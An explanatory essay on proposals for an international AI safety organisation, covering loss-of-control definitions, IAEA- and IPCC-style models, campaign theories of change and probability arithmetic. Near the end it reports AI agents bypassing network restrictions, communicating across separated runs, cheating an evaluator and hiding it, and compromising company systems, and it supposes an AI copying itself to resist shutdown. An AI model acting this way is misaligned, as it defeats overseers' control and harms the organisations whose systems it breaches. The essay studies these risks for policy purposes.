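# Founding an international AI safety organisation to reduce existential risk: how it is meant to work and what it assumes

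## What an international AI safety organisation would be

An international AI safety organisation is a body that several states create together to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals would have it do little more than publish scientific assessments, while others would have it send inspectors into data centres or build AI systems itself. A version with powers to inspect or verify is an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their nuclear technology peaceful. Researchers, campaigners, company executives and a UN secretary-general have all backed some form of the idea, often arguing that it could lower existential risk.

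### The risk, and the terms that describe it

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe but probably not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild. An engineered pathogen that killed everyone would be existential, and so would a tyranny that no later generation could overthrow. AI could contribute to such an outcome if people misuse it or lose control of it.

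Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. An example would be a system that uses its access to rented cloud servers to copy itself onto machines its developer cannot find, and keeps working after the developer has ordered it to stop. Definitions vary in which cases they include. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), uses a broader definition, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively cede control, as a government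 might if it came to rely on AI for so many decisions that nobody dared switch it off. The definition matters for an international body because inspectors who can look for a forbidden training run have no obvious way to look for gradual dependence on AI.

Loss of control and existential risk overlap but are not the same. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction; it might leave humanity alive but marginal indefinitely. Many such outcomes would still be existential catastrophes, since a permanent loss of humanity's potential counts as one even if nobody dies.

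Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of this is. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require AI systems that have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Some of the experts they cite consider extinction plausible, while others think that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a sceptical review from October 2026, rates the plausibility of loss of control scenarios as weak, but supports continued monitoring of the abilities that would contribute to them. That verdict still gives a reason to want an organisation that gathers evidence, but much less reason to want one that restricts development. The review also notes that national institutes already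 differ in focus. South Korea's includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The model behind ChatGPT was close to the frontier when the product launched in late 2022, and is now far behind it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, so any rule for frontier AI has to keep updating which models it covers. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outdid the best physicists, lawyers and military planners at their own work would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every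 grandmaster.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations or in numbers of specialised chips. Treaty designers are interested in it because chips are physical objects that outsiders can count. An agreement might apply only to training runs above a threshold, such as 100,000 chips (an illustrative figure). Verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are complying. Inspectors might compare the number of chips in a data centre with the number its government declared. Enforcement is what states or the organisation do after finding a violation.

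A theory of change sets out the steps by which someone expects an action to produce a result, and the assumption behind each step. For example, a campaign for lower speed limits saves lives only if parliament passes the law, the police enforce it, drivers slow down, and slower driving prevents deaths. Founding an organisation is likewise an early step, and later steps must also succeed before it reduces risk as its founders intend.

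### Why national laws might not be enough

Supporters argue for an international organisation largely because harm from AI crosses borders. A developer in one country can sell or release a system that people use everywhere, and a cyberweapon or pathogen made with its help will spread to other countries. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and extinction would be the extreme case. A country with 1 per cent of the world's population bears the full cost of restricting its own AI development, but 99 per cent of the people this protects live elsewhere. A government that considers only its own citizens will therefore do too little to reduce the risk.

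Governments also fear falling behind in AI, which could bring economic and military advantages. Opponents of regulation already argue that it hurts national competitiveness. Bengio and colleagues note that governments may face a trade-off between advancing their AI industries and adopting safety measures that slow them, particularly if they believe other countries are not adopting comparable measures. An agreement that bound all the main competitors could ease this fear if each could see that the others were keeping to it.

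How much an organisation would have to do depends on what governments want. If each would prefer to hold back as long as the others did, trustworthy information about what the others are doing might be nearly enough. If each would prefer to race ahead while the others held back, the agreement also needs penalties or rewards.

None of this proves that the world needs a new body. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination has drawbacks: it constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can mean long negotiations. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, distinguish five approaches to governing AI internationally, and only two of them involve creating new institutions. A powerful state can instead regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, as with export controls on chips. Governments can also apply existing international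 law to AI, or widen the remit of organisations they already have. Maas and Villalobos warn that states have in recent years tended to prefer extending old norms and adapting old bodies to founding new ones, and that proposals modelled on organisations set up decades ago often overlook this trend.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal predates ChatGPT by several years. Chidambaram's *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2017) called for a single international regulator for all applications of AI. In 2018 the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, a plan they revised in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Their plan was to regulate AI in general, from biased software to autonomous weapons, and they mentioned existential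 threats only in passing.

The organisation Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed would have begun as a forum that issued soft law, meaning guidelines, recommendations and standards that lack binding force, precise wording or an outside authority to interpret them. They reasoned that states would not hand over decisions that affect national security while the technology was so new and opinion so divided. But they expected powerful oversight and enforcement to become "indispensable" in the long run. By 2020 they had conceded that an existing body might take on the role, since the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and others had started work on AI policy.

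In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, brought the version centred on existential risk to a wide public. It predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a set threshold of capability or compute would come under an international authority with power to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. OpenAI suggested that companies could begin by adopting such rules voluntarily and that individual countries could follow. The authority would concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to national governments. It would govern the building of superintelligence, and OpenAI thought that trying to prevent this would be risky and difficult. The proposal exempted models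 well below the threshold and treated the risks of the AI then on sale as similar to those of other internet technologies, so its strictest rules would have applied to future products.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea within weeks. On 12 June 2023 he said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, as China Daily reported in *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He was less specific on 18 July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, where he welcomed calls for a new UN entity that might resemble the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He also named obstacles that people tend to miss when they compare AI to nuclear technology: powerful models were already available to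 the public, AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and private companies lead the field. By August 2026, a UN forum on AI was advancing while China sought to build an alternative structure, as Wyckoff reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

### Four models

The bodies that Guterres named do different jobs. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, ICAO sets standards for civil aviation, and the IPCC assesses the state of climate science. Ho and ten colleagues, including employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had just sorted the possible institutions for AI into four models, and either a new or an existing institution could take on any of them.

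A Commission on Frontier AI would resemble the IPCC. Governments would set it up to convene experts, who would assess what advanced AI can do, what dangers it poses and how to manage them. The hope is that agreeing on the facts would make it easier for governments to act together. Ho and colleagues consider this aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubt that the commission could achieve it. The latest IPCC assessment at the time had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was far less developed. Governments might also try to influence the findings in their own interests. A smaller, less official panel might keep up better with the technology.

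An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help states put them into practice and perhaps monitor compliance. It would most resemble ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Monitoring could be light, with states reporting on themselves as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could also examine whether each country's regulations meet the standard, as ICAO does, or inspect large data centres. More intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on. To encourage states to join, members could refuse AI imports from countries the organisation has not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that ICAO has not certified. Standard-setting is also slow compared with the pace of AI development.

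A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share it internationally. Ho and colleagues compare it with Gavi, the public-private partnership that supplies vaccines to poor countries, and with the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. Its main purpose would be to spread the benefits of AI, so it would affect existential risk only indirectly. It could offer access to its systems as a reward to states that accept safety rules, and a well-equipped neutral coalition might make falling behind in a race less frightening. But a system strong enough to serve those ends could also be dangerous in the wrong hands, and sharing it internationally would increase that risk.

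An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them compute, engineers and access to advanced models, so that they could work out how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. Its precedents are CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the ITER fusion experiment. Companies might refuse access to their models, which are among their most valuable assets. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that develop the most advanced systems, where their work may matter most.

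The paper also rates which objectives each function could serve. For managing geopolitical risk, it gives an unqualified yes only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, and a no to setting standards, building scientific consensus and doing safety research. If competition between states is the main danger, the versions of the organisation that are easiest to agree on would do little to reduce it.

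Maas and Villalobos use finer categories, sorting 49 proposals into seven kinds of institution: those for scientific consensus, political consensus and norms, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits. Emergency response has no counterpart among the four models.

### Treaty, organisation and campaign

A treaty is a binding agreement between states under international law, and has no staff or inspectors of its own. An international organisation is a standing body with members, officials and, in Erdélyi and Goldsmith's definition, at least one organ with a will distinct from that of its members.

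A treaty and an organisation can exist without each other. The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it now helps to uphold (with what Quartz called a mixed record). A treaty can also operate with very little organisation behind it. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit but no inspectorate. States sometimes cooperate through informal groups such as the G7, which has no founding treaty. A government could therefore sign an AI treaty that nobody has the means to check, or join an AI organisation that has no binding rules to apply.

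A non-profit that campaigns for a treaty or an organisation is different again. Private people found it under national law, and it has no authority over any state. One example is the International AI Governance Alliance, an initiative of the Center for Existential Safety whose founders chose Geneva as its seat. It aims to establish a global organisation to coordinate AI research and share out the economic gains, and to develop and enforce a treaty with strict safety standards. It can draft such a treaty and lobby for it, but only governments can make it binding. *Sharing the Global AI Governance Alliance* describes another civil-society initiative with an almost identical name, led by Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust, which also has no official standing. A private donor who wants to help found an international AI safety organisation will usually be paying for this kind of drafting,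 research and persuasion, in the hope that governments will act on it.

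## How founding one is supposed to lower existential risk, step by step

A donor who funds a campaign is at least seven steps away from reducing the risk of extinction. Campaigners and researchers have to persuade governments that the danger justifies costly action. Those governments have to found the organisation before companies build the systems it is meant to restrain, and the states where those companies work have to join. The organisation has to do its job, and someone has to notice violations and respond to them. Developers then have to change what they do, and that change has to remove a danger that would otherwise have led to catastrophe.

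| Step | Assumption behind it | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advocacy and evidence move governments | Leaders fail to act mainly because they lack information or feel no pressure | Well-briefed leaders accept the danger and race anyway |
| 2. States found the organisation in time | Negotiating takes less time than building dangerous AI | A company builds such a system while the talks continue |
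| 3. The states that matter join | Each prefers shared restraint to a race it might win | The United States or China stays out, or exempts its military projects |
| 4. The organisation performs its function | It gets access, expert staff and rules that keep up with the technology | Inspectors cannot tell forbidden training from permitted work |
| 5. Someone finds violations and answers them | Members would rather confront a powerful violator than look away | Inspectors report a breach and nothing follows |
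| 6. Developers behave differently | Companies comply instead of hiding or relocating their work | Dangerous projects move to countries outside the agreement |
| 7. Risk falls | The restrained projects were a main source of danger, and people use the time gained | Safety research stalls, or catastrophe comes from AI below the threshold |

The table describes an agency with inspectors, and other designs change the middle rows. A commission that only assesses evidence has no violations to find, so in its fifth step governments act on its findings. A joint research project needs developers to adopt the safety methods it invents.

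Some of these assumptions are much easier to test than others. A campaign can learn within months whether politicians respond to briefings, but it may not discover that negotiations were too slow until somebody has built the system. The last step is the hardest to test because, if the world survives, it might have done so without the organisation. That step also depends on how much time safety research needs. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that even a decade would probably be too short if humans did all the work. Trustworthy AI systems might then finish the research in a few years. On that view, a two-year delay would do little by itself.

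### How campaigners draw the sequence

Campaigners describe the early steps in the most detail. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) explains the plan of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international prohibition on artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its chart works backwards from the prohibition to what the staff already do. According to the paper, only a powerful coalition of countries could negotiate and enforce a ban. A country will push for one only if the officials who handle its security negotiations want it, and such officials seldom take bold positions unprompted. They respond to colleagues, family, the news, legislators and voters. ControlAI therefore briefs lawmakers and journalists, advertises to the public and helps supporters write to their representatives.

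Miotti and colleagues add that awareness must spread widely, because officials ignore a demand from one small faction. It must also concern extinction in particular, because people who merely dislike AI will settle for half-measures. They think ignorance is the main obstacle, because most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain the risk, and a single honest conversation often wins one over.

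The campaign's results support part of this. ControlAI (2026) reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, which gained more than 110 supporters in little over a year. But the statement they sign calls for binding British regulation of the most powerful AI systems and does not mention an international ban, and lawmakers risk little by signing it. One supporter went further and tabled an amendment recognising superintelligence as a threat to national security. Parliament had not yet considered it when an outside evaluation, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, appeared.

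In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that good arguments make treaties possible. A naval arms race continued for years after the First World War despite its great cost. Leicht argues that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible only once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need of more ships. If AI is similar, a campaign could inform every legislator in the G7 and still not secure a treaty until incentives changed, which the campaign could not bring about.

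The later steps get much less space. ControlAI covers enforcement in one sentence, which lists formal agreements, inspection regimes, sanctions and multilateral monitoring as tools a coalition would have. It doesn't say who would inspect, who would decide on sanctions or how long the ban would have to last. In a footnote, Miotti and colleagues give a fuller list of six barriers to success. Five come before any ban: ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture as it grows, its estimates of what money buys have to be right, it has to keep raising funds, the issue has to become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries, and governments have to act on a correct understanding of the risk. The sixth covers nearly everything else. Either the major powers, including the United States and China, have to join and try to enforce the ban globally, or the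 coalition has to be strong enough to deter those that stay out.

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants a global halt to frontier AI development until people can do it safely and under democratic control. In its *Theory of Change*, it argues that experts and the public are already worried, so something else must explain why no pause exists. It cites a figure of 86 per cent of AI researchers who consider the control problem real and important. Its main explanation for the lack of a pause is the race between companies and between countries. Politicians who understood the risk might still refuse to slow down because they want the economic and strategic benefits. PauseAI therefore disagrees with ControlAI about the first step, though not consistently. When it describes its lobbying, it too calls a lack of information and emotional understanding the core issue.

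PauseAI offers two routes to a pause. One is a treaty that a small group of countries starts at a summit and others later join, as happened with blinding laser weapons and with CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The other works through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so PauseAI argues that a halt at any of the three would halt the industry. This route needs no international organisation. However, chips already in data centres would keep running, and a state cut off from new ones would have a strong incentive to make its own.

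Neither route goes much beyond reaching an agreement. PauseAI lists four activities (growing the movement, protesting, lobbying and informing the public), all of which serve the first two steps. Its separate proposal does address a problem with the fourth step, which is that tracking chips works only while training is expensive. PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. An agreement could therefore work for years and then fail once training became too cheap to monitor. The proposal suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods.

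A campaign can reasonably make its most detailed plans for the steps it can influence. But the value of a briefing also depends on what happens after the treaty, so a donor has to make a numerical estimate of that too.

### The arithmetic

Plans that depend on many steps fail more often than people expect. Farnam Street's *Mental Model* quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who say that a complex system such as a nuclear reactor may be likely to fail if it has many components, even when each one is unlikely to fail. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, all seven succeed only 48 per cent of the time.

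A simple formula applies this to the organisation:

Reduction in risk = R × p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × e, minus any risk the organisation adds

R is the existential risk from AI if nobody founds the organisation. The first two steps are combined in p1, the chance that states are persuaded and found it in time. The chance that the states that matter join is p2, the chance that the organisation performs its function is p3, and the chance that violations are detected and answered is p4. The last term, e, is the share of R that a working organisation removes by changing what developers do. Each p assumes the step before it has succeeded. For example, p2 is the chance that China and the United States join once governments are alarmed enough to have founded the organisation, which may be much higher than the chance one would give today.

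The values below are illustrative, with R at 10 per cent in both cases.

| Term | Pessimist | Optimist | Optimist ÷ pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1: founded in time | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| p2: key states join | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| p3: performs its function | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| p4: violations answered | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| e: share of risk removed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Reduction in risk | 0.22 points | 1.9 points | 8.7 |

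The pessimist expects the organisation to lower existential risk from 10 per cent to about 9.8, and the optimist to about 8.1. They never differ by more than a factor of two on any one term, yet their estimates of the reduction differ nearly ninefold. The largest single source of disagreement is whether the organisation is founded in time. With these numbers, politics matters more than inspection technology. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's figures for founding and joining alone, the pessimist's estimate of the reduction would rise to 0.76 percentage points, whereas accepting only the optimist's other figures would raise it to 0.54.

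People can disagree even more about R. An optimist about the organisation who puts R at 1 per cent expects a reduction of 0.19 percentage points, less than the pessimist expects with R at 10 per cent.

It is easy to forget the final step of subtracting any risk the campaign itself adds. In the online discussion of ControlAI's plan, *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one commenter argued that warnings about AI risk had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments could start an arms race in the same way. A co-author replied that entrepreneurs and researchers had just carried on doing their jobs, whereas decisions in democracies involve many more people, which should favour caution. Suppose the commenter is partly right and the campaign adds 0.3 percentage points of risk (again an illustrative figure). The optimist still expects a large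 benefit, but the pessimist should now oppose the campaign. This harm would occur even if the later steps failed, so it is not multiplied by their small probabilities of success.

The same author rejected this kind of accounting, arguing that a global ban requires mass awareness, so there is no need to weigh awareness's good and bad effects. That is persuasive to someone who thinks, as the author does, that humanity will almost certainly die without a ban, because awareness can then add hardly any risk. The argument fails if R is 10 per cent, because a step that is necessary for success can still do more harm than good on average if success is unlikely and the step has its own dangers.

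### Where multiplying misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this way of reasoning the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance and got about 2 per cent overall. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably failed to imagine how different the race would look once Trump had won the early stages. People also overlook other routes to the same result and avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

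The first of these errors could be serious, because one crisis might raise several probabilities at once. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI disaster that frightens every major government, that each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance after it, and that the pessimist's figures are averages over worlds with and without the disaster. Multiplying those averages gives a 4 per cent chance that all four steps succeed. Working out the two kinds of world separately gives 14 per cent, and the expected reduction in risk rises from 0.22 points to 0.70. The formula is still correct, but p2, the chance that the leading states join once the organisation is founded, has to rise from 40 to 65 per cent, because the disaster has happened in most of the worlds where states found it.

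The formula also treats each step as either a success or a failure. An organisation that China refused to join might still make American companies more careful. If it kept a fifth of its effect without China, the pessimist's estimate would rise from 0.22 points to 0.28. A partial success could instead do harm, because rules that bind only the most careful developers may let less careful ones take the lead. The formula omits any value from failed attempts. Negotiations that collapse could still leave inspection tools, trained staff and a draft treaty that governments can use after a crisis.

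Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI give themselves about a 10 per cent chance of achieving a ban with the budget in their title, a figure they say comes mostly from gut feeling. In the online discussion, one of them described listing the barriers and assigning each a conditional probability, but worried that every extra barrier would push the product down arbitrarily. The author relied on a gut estimate instead, which the exercise had lowered somewhat. The product depends heavily on the probability assigned to each barrier. With six barriers, a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each gives 1.6 per cent overall, while 10 per cent overall requires an average of 68 per cent per barrier. Nobody can estimate most of these chances well enough to tell 50 from 68.

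Some people defend multiplying the probabilities of each step. Yudkowsky most harshly criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that such a model makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take and how much can go wrong. He had used conditional probabilities and had wanted cryonics to succeed. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. The method seems most useful for finding where two people disagree. The final figure deserves much less trust, particularly when quoted without the steps.

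### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a different test. The proponent of a policy tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. This can show that a proposal is what the group calls an applause light, an appeal to values that nobody opposes. "An international agency for safe AI" could be one until somebody works out what would happen if its inspectors arrived at a data centre and the guards called the defence ministry.

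The writer also has to ask whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests given what the others do. In the group's example, a writer who imagines an international agreement on AI safety may forget that countries that would otherwise be racing are probably looking for a way out of it. If actors in the story neglect their interests, the writer should explain why.

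Writing a story can reveal a missing step, which multiplying probabilities rarely does. The group wanted its next scenario to have the United States and China agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform human programmers. It realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. Someone filling in the formula might simply have chosen a lower value for p3, but the group added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story and changed its current policy priorities.

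The finished scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Each country regulates its own companies and the others verify what it is doing, so there is no global regulator. The group calls this Plan A. It is recommending the deal, not predicting it, but it does predict the effects that follow.

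Critics still found gaps in the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that it avoids the hardest part of the bargaining. China would get access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but contains no procedure for making decisions. Both criticisms concern the third and fourth steps, and both were easier to make because the plan was specific.

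The AI Futures Project accepts that a good story is only a minimum requirement. A scenario follows one path and does not show which parts its authors are sure of. Writing it can also make them overconfident, because people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them.

Probabilities can correct for that, and the group has supplied some. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does. Kokotajlo also thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If we take R as 50 per cent to illustrate that view, Plan A would remove 35 percentage points of risk if it happened, so its expected benefit would be about 2 to 7 points. The optimist's expected benefit is 1.9 points, near the bottom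 of that range, even though the optimist gives the four steps a 27 per cent chance of success. The group is less hopeful about an agreement than the optimist, but it starts from a much higher estimate of the danger.

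## Organisations that pool evidence and certify safety standards

Two kinds of organisation would ask much less of governments than Plan A does. One would assess the evidence about AI and publish its findings, and the other would write safety standards and certify the countries that apply them. Neither could order anyone to halt a training run, so governments should find them easier to accept. But both would have to reduce risk indirectly, by changing what governments believe or by making lax regulation expensive.

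### Scientific panels

The usual model for an organisation that pools evidence is the IPCC. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* recounts that scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss the warming climate, and that the IPCC followed in 1988. In 1995 the IPCC reported that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Supporters of an AI panel hope for a similar sequence, in which governments trust the findings because their own experts took part.

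*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (October 2023), outlined a panel that would regularly assess what AI could do, what risks it posed and when it might reach technical milestones. The proposal's seven authors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The panel would cover only safety and security, leaving other subjects to other forums, and would avoid acquiring any authority to regulate or make policy. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information.

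That last condition matters more for AI than it did for the climate. The IPCC relies mostly on public and academic research, but industry produced 51 of the most notable AI models in 2023 and universities only 15. By 2022, more than 70 per cent of new AI PhDs were going into industry. A panel that read only journals would miss much of what the companies know. If it relied on the companies' goodwill to learn more, it might hesitate to criticise them.

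The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to the proposed panel's work. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the interim edition was written. Representatives of thirty countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent, but Bengio had full editorial control. The writers used only published sources and could not take in classified or proprietary data. Ireland's representative dissented, calling the tone "excessively negative".

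Pouget and colleagues doubt that any one body can be fast, rigorous and politically accepted all at once. The IPCC gets its political weight from a slow procedure in which representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each report line by line. A full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused it of making optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend two separate efforts. The UN would run a slow process with governments deeply involved, and another body would publish an annual assessment of advanced AI written mainly by independent scientists.

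The UN chose something closer to the second design. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, as UN India's *AI explained* notes. Its mandate is to be policy-relevant but not "policy-prescriptive" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The panel has at least worked quickly, publishing a preliminary report less than a year after its creation, in time for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and a brief in September on an incident from that summer.

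The incident began during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that AI agents bypassed network restrictions between May and July and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control (capability, propensity and opportunity) had coincided in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but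 made no recommendations.

Experts disagreed about the incident even though it was well documented. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do. OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal and removed the legitimate ways of reaching it, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They see the incident as a failure of security and oversight, for which corporate liability is already a legal remedy, and they object to language that attributes motives to software. They also criticise the panel as opaque. The panel did say that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, so the two sides agree about part of the cause. They disagree about whether anything new happened, which governments need to know before they can decide whether existing law is enough.

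### Has any policy followed?

At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Showing that governments were informed is much easier than showing that they have since done something they would not have done anyway.

The best candidate is the Security Council's meeting on 23 September, its first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. But the panel had published its brief only two days earlier, and ministerial meetings take longer than that to arrange. The brief is therefore very unlikely to have caused the meeting, though it may have influenced what ministers said. Ministers also had other reasons to worry. OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the incident themselves, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had investigated it. On the day of the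 meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

A shared account of the incident did not bring the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, together in the Council either. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes them as responding from opposite positions. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But the United States had made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so it was evidently willing to cooperate on some of the same dangers outside the UN.

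The declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris that November lists the earlier efforts that prepared the ground, including the Security Council meeting and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", but it mentions no scientific panel. It does name misalignment and loss of control, the subjects of the September brief, among the risks to address, and Bengio's own organisation, LawZero, endorsed it. The panels may well have helped to make such terms familiar to diplomats, though that is far less than securing a law or a treaty.

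The International AI Safety Report has had more time to influence policy, but its effect is just as hard to isolate. Officials do pay attention to it. In February 2026, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute joined Bengio to discuss the new edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Such reports may take years to have an effect, since the IPCC needed seven years to reach its best-known sentence. But *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* points out that in 2024, when it was published, some people in the industry expected human-level AI within three years.

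### When agreeing on the facts is enough

Leicht's objection to campaigns, that good arguments don't change governments' incentives, also applies to panels. An example with illustrative figures shows which part of the objection is right. Suppose each of two countries would gain 10 by racing to build advanced AI. Each country that races also adds some risk of a catastrophe in which both would lose 100.

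| Risk each racer adds | A country's net gain from racing, whatever the other does | Result for each if both race | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +7 | +4 | Both race, and neither wants an agreement to stop |
| 8% | +2 | −6 | Both race, although an agreement to stop would benefit both |
| 12% | −2 | −14 | Both stop without an agreement |

Evidence can change what a government wants to do, because its incentives depend partly on how much danger it believes there is. If a panel persuaded both governments that the risk was 8 per cent rather than 3, they would keep racing but would now have a reason to negotiate. Supporters of panels usually have this effect in mind, but it achieves little unless someone then builds an organisation that can check compliance. If the panel persuaded them that the risk was 12 per cent, they would stop racing of their own accord.

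Fear of losing the race makes this harder. Suppose a country loses 5 if it holds back while the other races. Each would then keep racing against a determined rival until the added risk reached 15 per cent. Between 10 and 15 per cent, each would stop if it trusted the other to stop too. Each would therefore need information about its rival's behaviour as much as information about the technology, but a scientific panel supplies only information about the technology.

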